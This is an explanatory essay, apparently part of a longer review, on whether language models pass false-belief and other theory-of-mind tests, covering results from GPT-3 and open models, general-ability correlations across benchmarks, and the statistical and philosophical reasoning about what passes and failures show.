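GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5% of passages. A model that ignored whether Sean had watched would get 50%, because every passage has a matching version with the opposite answer. This fits fairly well with the low score on Kosinski's tasks, since a model with 74.5% accuracy would get eight stories in a row right only about 9% of the time.

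People were right 82.7% of the time, but their lead over GPT-3 depends on which participants are included. Of the 1,156 people who took part, 513 gave a wrong answer to a check question about where the object really was at the start or end. Trott and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude such people, and kept 613 answers. Accuracy was 55.8% without any exclusions, and 73.1% among everyone who named one of the two places, which is slightly below GPT-3. The exclusions seem reasonable, because most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place and probably came from people who weren't paying attention.

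In the more informative analysis, Trott and colleagues predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's log-odds and the wording of the passage. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction, which should not have happened if GPT-3's word probabilities had captured everything people were using. The researchers concluded that people rely on something besides the statistics of language, at least as GPT-3 reflects them.

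That conclusion is mainly about people, and it doesn't show whether GPT-3's right answers came from shallow associations or from something more like attributing beliefs. Since GPT-3 was less accurate than the people in the analysis, its probabilities were unlikely to account for all of people's sensitivity to what Sean saw.

### Forty-one open models

Results from one model are weak evidence about language models in general, and OpenAI has since withdrawn this model. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test on 41 open models from five families (sets of models that one developer has built in similar ways), using the same passages and human answers.

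In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log-odds reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. As with GPT-3, no model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's responses.

The gap is easier to see by measuring how much more often people or models name the original place when the character was away than when she watched. With equal numbers of each kind of passage, this difference is twice the accuracy minus 100. It is about 65 percentage points for people, 49 for the best models and 13 for the average model.

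Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the best model was less than half the size of the largest, which had 32 billion. In a supplementary test, seven bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%. The 34% figure therefore depends heavily on how many small models the researchers included, and isn't an estimate of how common the ability is among language models. They also left out the leading closed models, which may well do better.

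Both models and people were also more likely to choose the original place when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". John has the same evidence in both cases, so theory of mind doesn't predict this difference, but the word-association account does. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints that John is mistaken, because a speaker who believed he was right could have said that he knows where the book is. A model could learn this from text in which "thinks" often introduces something false.

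A reader with a theory of mind can take this hint from the verb, but the hint shouldn't outweigh the character's evidence, and in people it didn't. The verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what the character saw affected people more than it affected any model. By a rough calculation from the study's statistics, the verb shifted people's answers by at most about 25 points, compared with 65 for what the character saw.

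### Tracking events and tracking beliefs during training

The hint did outweigh the evidence in at least one of these models for much of its training. Rivière and colleagues tested Olmo2 and Pythia models saved at many stages of training. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model favoured the original place in passages of this kind, averaged over training. The percentages are calculated from its accuracy.

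| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David was away during the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Changing the verb shifted the answers by 28 to 38 points, while changing what David saw shifted them by only 8 to 18. These averages include early versions of the model that had learned very little, so they understate the finished model's results. By the end of its main training, the model was slightly better than chance when David had been away and the sentence gave no hint. Later training on instructions and human preferences improved this score markedly but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

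Rivière and colleagues also asked about Marta, who moved the wine and so always knows where it is. With "Marta thinks", the model still favoured the garage. It was also more likely to favour the garage if David had been away, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows. The word-association account predicts this kind of interference. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark in Ullman's story of the cat, but a closing remark in that story could have caused the mistake, and these passages have no such remark.

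These results would be less damaging if the model were generally confused about the story. Rivière and colleagues therefore tested what they call situation modelling, the ability to keep track of what happened, by asking where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, and who put it in each place. Accuracy on the two location questions and on who moved the object to its final place rose earlier in training than false-belief accuracy and generally stayed higher.

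So tracking events and tracking beliefs develop partly in sequence, with events first. We would expect this order if the model uses its record of events to work out beliefs, but also if it is just improving in general and questions about events are easier. A concurrent study of Olmo2 by Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise found that the model learned grammar much earlier than it learned to handle false beliefs. A control question of similar difficulty, such as what an outdated photograph of the garage shows, would help separate the two explanations. If the model learned to answer that question at the same stage as the false-belief question, the improvement would probably not be specific to minds.

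The model was best at tracking the beliefs of the person who first put the object somewhere, yet it couldn't reliably identify that person. Throughout training, it tended to name the person who moved the object later. If the model names Marta as the person who put the wine in the garage, it is hard to see how it could infer that David expects to find it there because he put it there. It may be getting the answer about David some other way.

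Neither more text nor a larger model was enough alone. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, stayed at about chance after training on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The Olmo2 models trained on around 4 to 5 trillion tokens, but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, also failed to improve. Increasing size and training text also makes a model better at many other things, so the general-ability account is harder to dismiss.

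### Why almost any two benchmarks correlate

Larger models trained on more text tend to do better on algebra, history and false-belief stories. Scores on any two of these will therefore tend to correlate across a varied group of models, even if the tests have nothing else in common.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of mental tests in people. Ilić and Gignac then estimated a general factor, as psychologists do for people. Two studies from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, report stronger general factors.

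| | Models | Tests | Variation in scores that the main factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, as Ilić and Gignac summarise earlier research | – | – | 40–50% |

In the last of the model studies, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge were an exception, correlating at only 0.04. The study is small, and some of its correlations rest on as few as five models.

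Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, the average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict. So size explains some of the correlation, but what remains is still about as strong as the correlation between mental tests in people.

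Kearns also reports that a single dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, but that several smaller factors replaced it in a statistical model that included size. That model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%, and he found nearly the same smaller factors with the rescaling alone. The rescaling therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, so the comparison doesn't show that the factor was only size. Language models of the same size can also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and more or better text could improve all of a model's scores together.

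### Do social tests separate from the rest?

If theory of mind is partly distinct from general ability in language models, scores on social tests should correlate with each other more strongly than the general factor predicts. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and none for social ability. As Kearns notes, the study covered only 29 models, and its statistical model fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading, but none of their 12 tests measured theory of mind.

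Kearns comes closest. Detecting sarcasm, recognising a humorous change to a name and judging causes all loaded strongly on one of his factors, meaning that scores on them rose with it. He interprets the factor partly as "semantic intuition". But logical deduction and spotting fallacies also loaded on it, though less strongly, and it was more closely related to model size than any of his other main factors. He had no false-belief test either, so his data can't show whether scores on one would have followed those for sarcasm or those for deduction more closely.

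Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between theory of mind and pragmatics, but they didn't check whether a general factor could explain it. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a typical test correlated at 0.81 with the general factor. Two such tests with nothing else in common would correlate at 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66, almost the same as 0.68. General ability could therefore easily explain the link, but this comparison doesn't show that it does, because the two studies used different models and tests.

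No study cited here analyzes false-belief stories, other social tests and a broad set of non-social tests together, so none adequately tests whether theory of mind is distinct from general ability in language models.

### Taking general ability out of a correlation

A researcher with all three kinds of score could calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same general score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that false-belief scores correlate with irony scores at 0.80 and with a general score at 0.90, and that irony scores correlate with the general score at 0.85.

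If general ability were all that the two social tests shared, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The observed correlation is only 0.035 higher. The formula divides this excess by a measure of how much variation general ability leaves unexplained in the two tests:

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)] = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

Controlling for general ability reduces the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.15. Among equally capable models, those that do better on false beliefs would be only slightly more likely to do better on irony, so the 0.80 correlation is weaker evidence for a shared social ability than it looks.

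The partial correlation is very sensitive to its inputs. It would have been 0.33 if the two social tests had correlated at 0.84, and −0.02 if they had correlated at 0.76. Noise in the general score also matters, because controlling for a noisy score removes only part of the effect of general ability. If the score's reliability were 0.95, which is very good by ordinary standards, correcting for the noise would lower the partial correlation from 0.15 to about −0.03.

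Controlling for the general score can also remove some of the theory of mind that a researcher is trying to measure. In HellaSwag, one of Ilić and Gignac's reasoning tests, models choose what happens next in everyday scenes. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right continuation is that she gets the dog wet. Working out what she wants helps in choosing it, so a general score that includes HellaSwag may already reflect some theory of mind. It would be safer to build the general score from tests such as algebra and programming, and to add stories about outdated photographs or signs, which make demands on reading and memory similar to those of theory-of-mind tests.

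### Too few independent models

It takes about 170 independent models for the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.15 to exclude zero. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are slight variations on one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing models of the same size with similar names. Their results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but models with different names can still be closely related.

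Models from the same family also tend to give similar answers, as Trott and colleagues found with their 41 models. Suppose scores within a family correlate at 0.5, which is another invented figure. By a standard formula for clustered samples, 41 models in five families would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, so a partial correlation of 0.15 would be almost uninformative.

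Model families are not fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same public text. That text may include the tests. A model that has seen more of the tests would do better on several at once, which would look like general ability, or like a shared social ability if the leaked tests were social. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own testing, so the available models are not a random sample.

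Scores near the maximum cause a different problem. The better models now differ too little on ordinary false-belief stories for their scores to correlate with anything. Many of the 41 open models score so close to 50% that much of the variation between them is luck. Researchers need stories of moderate difficulty for the models they compare. Alternatively, they can change the story for a single model, as Rivière and colleagues did when they asked about Marta instead of David. If David's absence changes the answer about Marta, the model has made a mistake about her evidence, regardless of its general ability or how few models there are to compare it with.

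## Deciding what a failed prediction shows

Suppose that across forty models, scores on false-belief stories turn out to be unrelated to scores on irony. The claim that the better models have a theory of mind predicted a positive correlation, so something is wrong. But the claim didn't produce that prediction alone. The researcher also assumed that both tests work, that the models differ enough for their scores to correlate, and that understanding irony depends on working out what a speaker believes. If *H* is the claim, *A*₁ to *A*₃ are the assumptions and *O* is the predicted result, the reasoning was

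if *H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and *A*₃, then *O*.

Since *O* is false, at least one of the other four is false too, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Freiesleben applies it to tests of language models. He quotes the psychologist Leonard Simms, who says that when theory and data conflict, the measure may be inadequate, the theory may need changing, or both. Simms was writing about building psychological scales, and his list leaves out a possibility that matters for language models, that they don't have the ability.

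| Where the fault may lie | Example | What else we should then find |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The irony questions penalise cautious answers | The correlation appears when the questions ask which reading is more likely |
| An auxiliary assumption | The models are too similar for their scores to correlate | The correlation appears in a more varied group |
| The network | Understanding irony doesn't depend on attributing beliefs | People's scores on equally good tests are unrelated too |
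| The attribution | The models pass false-belief stories without working out what anybody believes | Their answers don't follow changes in a character's evidence |

Each explanation predicts something further, so a researcher can usually tell them apart with more tests.

### When doubting the benchmark protects the claim

Freiesleben advises that, in many cases, researchers should doubt the benchmark first, because people who build tests for language models have only recently begun to check that those tests work. He also warns that changing the network changes the meaning of the construct, so two researchers who expect different things of "reasoning" mean different things by the word.

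This is good advice for false-belief tests. Several of the stories have intended answers that most people reject, and at least one doesn't give enough information for an answer. But the advice protects a claim from refutation if researchers doubt only the tests that a model fails. Freiesleben's own example is a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The reasoning test could be the faulty one. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, follow-up questions about faux pas undermined both LLaMA2-70B's excellent score and GPT-4's poor one. When Kosinski improved his own test, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 20%.

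An excuse for a failure should lead to a new prediction that could turn out false. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers supposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

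De Haan and colleagues offer an excuse of this kind when they say that models failed the two stories about Adu's flower because a reader has to picture the scene. Keller and Eisenmann similarly note that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. If this explanation is right, models should also fail other stories that require picturing a scene.

De Haan and colleagues cite one such failure, on a story in which a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls and bursts, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude with thinking on and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. But Claude with thinking off got full marks on the sarcasm stories, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks on the story about a see-through shoe box, which also seems to require picturing a scene. The excuse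 therefore predicts the results poorly, and the ambiguity of the two flower stories is a better explanation.

Freiesleben doesn't say when to stop doubting the benchmark. It would be reasonable to stop once most people give the intended answer, the model passes the comprehension checks, and the failure recurs in newly worded stories. After that, the most likely mistake is attributing a theory of mind to the model.

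### Kosinski's dilemma

The same choice arises when a model passes. In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski's first preprint said we must either accept that the standard tests are valid and concede that models that pass them have a theory of mind, or deny that the models have one and re-examine, perhaps discard, tests that psychologists have used on people for decades. Ullman reads Kosinski as choosing the first option. Kosinski is more guarded in his later version, where he calls it a "curious possibility" that such models could be credited with theory of mind and says he doesn't expect to settle the question.

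GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's altered stories, so the dilemma had not really arisen yet. But he expected later models to pass both these and the standard stories, so he also argued that the dilemma is false. When we decide what is going on in somebody's mind, we consider both their answers and how they probably produced them. It would be rude to ignore a shopkeeper who said "have a nice day", but we can ignore a recording of the same words triggered by a detector at the door. Children have encountered far less language than a language model has, and we have reason to think that the two are built differently. A test can therefore be valid for children but not for models, just as the mirror test is not valid for the robot programmed to pass it.

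Ullman is right that the dilemma fails, but this removes a reason to think that models have a theory of mind without giving a reason to think that they don't. We know how the recording and the robot work, whereas Ullman admits that it is hard to know what is inside a language model. To argue that models don't have a theory of mind, he relies partly on the altered stories and partly on a strong initial presumption. He thinks we should start with this presumption because people readily see minds where there are none, as when they attribute moods to the wind.

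Sceptics can also make their view impossible to refute, by attributing every pass to some unknown shortcut. Ullman declined to publish a program for generating altered stories, because a developer could train a model on its output until the model handled nearly every case without reasoning about minds. That is a fair worry about publishing test items, but a sceptic can still say in advance what kind of result would change his mind. Ullman partly does this by listing principled kinds of variation, such as changing what a character can see or asking about every person in the story. He also believes that machines could in principle have any human mental ability.

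### One failed multiplication

Ullman also argues that a telling failure should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its score is above 99%, but the failure is good evidence that it memorised its answers, because a general method of multiplying should also work on larger numbers.

Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what somebody knows how to do, from performance, what they manage on a particular occasion. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, apply this distinction to language models. They say we should hesitate to conclude that a model lacks theory of mind if it fails the transparent-bag story because it doesn't know what "transparent" means. They point out that when psychologists reduced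 the other demands of false-belief tasks, some young children showed abilities that similar tasks had hidden.

We can often distinguish a slip from a missing method. Suppose the right answer to an arithmetic problem is 55,593. Someone who writes 55,493 has probably made a mistake in carrying, and will get it right with pencil and paper. Pencil and paper won't help a machine that only looks up answers. So anyone who attributes a model's failure to performance rather than to a missing method should name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the model then answers correctly.

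However, a test that removes the obstacle must not also give away the answer. GPT-4 did far better on stories about transparent containers when told that the character recognised what was inside, but working that out was part of the test.

### How much one failure should count

We can make Ullman's argument more precise with some invented numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has the ability and that it uses a shortcut. A model with the ability passes a standard story 95% of the time, and a model with the shortcut passes 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds by how likely it is under the first explanation, divided by how likely it is under the second. After ten independent passes, the odds in favour of the ability are

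(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72,

which is a probability of about 63%. Ten passes in a row have moved it only 13 points, because both explanations predicted them.

The model then fails an altered story. A model with the ability would fail it 10% of the time, and a model with the shortcut 80% of the time. The odds that this model has the ability therefore fall to 1.72 × 0.10 / 0.80 ≈ 0.21, a probability of about 18%. The model would have to pass 39 standard stories to offset this one failure.

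This supports Ullman because the two explanations give different probabilities of passing the altered story, not because failures generally matter more than successes. A pass would also have been informative, raising the odds by a factor of 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, about as much as 28 standard passes. Someone who shares Ullman's presumption and starts at 10% would reach about 46% after ten standard passes and one altered pass.

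The 10% is the figure that researchers are most likely to guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

| How often an able reader fails the altered story | Odds after the failure | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 18% |
| 40% | 0.86 | 46% |
| 80% | 1.72 | 63% |

If able readers fail 40% of the time, the researcher ends up slightly less confident than when she started. If they fail as often as a model using the shortcut, the failure is no evidence. This is why human controls are important. Pang and colleagues suggest that if a model attributes a false belief when the container is transparent, its developers have probably trained it to solve false-belief tasks. But in one experiment with transparent containers, most people gave the same answer without any such training.

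The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If the ten standard stories are one story with different names, a shortcut that works on one will work on them all, so passing all ten is little more evidence than passing one. The probability after the failure is then about 12%, not 18%. Failures can be related too. Suppose the model fails three altered stories, and able readers fail each one 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability falls to 18%. If all three happen because the model doesn't know what "transparent" means, they count as one failure and the probability is 46%.

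How the researcher found the failure also matters. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* quotes Kosinski as pointing out that Ullman chose two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and wrote eight altered versions. Suppose a researcher tries ten altered stories and reports only that the model failed at least one. A model with the ability would fail at least one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and a model using the shortcut would almost always do so. The odds that the model has the ability therefore fall only to about 1.12, a probability of 53%. Selective reporting can't easily explain Ullman's results, because GPT-3.5 preferred the original answer on 15 of 16 questions. But Ullman says he didn't list every case he tried, and a complete list would have made the evidence stronger.

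### Four verdicts on the same evidence

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from similar mixtures of passes and failures, partly because they locate the fault in different places.

Some conclude that the models have a robust theory of mind. Hu and colleagues cite an early report that credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind". The best evidence for this view now comes from reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5 Sally-Anne stories, Strange Stories and questions about beliefs about beliefs, and it made one partial mistake. But they acknowledge that these tests are well known and that GPT-5 could have learned their general form. Anyone who accepts this view also has to attribute the failures on other tests to faults in those tests or to lapses in using an ability the models have.

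Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no theory-like model of minds. Their argument is stronger than one based on a few odd failures, because they derived their predictions from a definition and then tested whether the model's answers were consistent with each other. But their evidence covers only one model from 2024, and we don't know how consistent people's answers would be on the same problems.

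Another possible conclusion is that models have part of a theory of mind. Many models correctly say what a character doesn't know but then mispredict what she will do, which fits this conclusion. However, almost any mixture of results could count as partial ability. The conclusion is useful only if it specifies which part is missing, for example that models infer a character's ignorance but don't use it to predict her actions.

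De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have become better at finding answers that the underlying models could already produce. They rely on work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them find right answers more efficiently, but only on problems that the underlying model could already solve in some of its attempts. On this view, GPT-3.5 may have been able to solve Ullman's stories, but the unusual prompts interfered. De Haan and colleagues also treat acting as if one has a skill as the same as having it, so they make no claim about theory-like computation.

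They propose testing this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the underlying model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, its pass@20 is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%, so it can produce the right answer. But most false-belief questions have only two plausible answers, and guessing at random between them gives a pass@10 of about 99.9% too. A high pass@*k* on these questions therefore can't distinguish theory of mind from guessing. The measure would work better with tasks that are hard to solve by luck, such as Kosinski's, each of which requires correct answers to 16 prompts. Someone guessing between two answers to each prompt would have only about a 0.15% chance of solving a given task in 100 attempts.

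### Narrowing the claim

If the attribution seems to be at fault, a researcher can often restrict it to particular models, formats or tasks rather than abandon it completely.

A claim about a model should specify the model's version and settings, since Claude gave different answers to the same stories with thinking on and with thinking off. Claims this specific soon go out of date. Ullman compares testing one system after another to the punishment of the Danaides in Greek myth, who had to fill a basin full of holes. By the time someone has shown that one model lacks an ability, someone else is claiming that the next model has it. A failure or success in one model doesn't automatically apply to another.

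The question format matters if, for example, a model reliably chooses the correct one of two options but does much worse when answering in its own words. The claim should then cover only questions that offer options, unless the difference disappears when the free answers are scored another way.

Restricting the tasks is harder to do well. Suppose a model solves 54 of the 60 phone-call pairs about Leila and her passport, but only 6 of the 60 pairs that depend on what she sees. Here are three narrower claims that would fit these results:

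- The model works out what characters believe from what they have been told, but not from what they can see.
- The model works out what characters believe, except when there are clear plastic folders.
- The model solves 90% of these phone-call pairs and 10% of these sight pairs.

The first claim predicts how the model will do on stories that nobody has tried. The model should succeed if Marek leaves Leila a note or she overhears him talking about the move, and fail if she watches him through a window. The second claim predicts that the model will get the window story right, so one new set of stories could test which is right. The third claim is true but only restates the score, so it would hold whether the model reasoned about testimony or had memorised something about phone calls.

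A narrowed claim is more than a restatement of a test score if it predicts both successes and failures on new items. The researcher has to test those predictions on new stories, because she chose the claim to fit the old ones. If she has to add another exception after each new set of stories, first for windows, then for mirrors, then for open doors, she is only listing results.

She should also reconsider the name, because someone who hears that a model has "a theory of mind for phone calls" may still expect it to account for the fact that Leila can see what is in front of her. Saying that the model tracks what characters have been told would be clearer.
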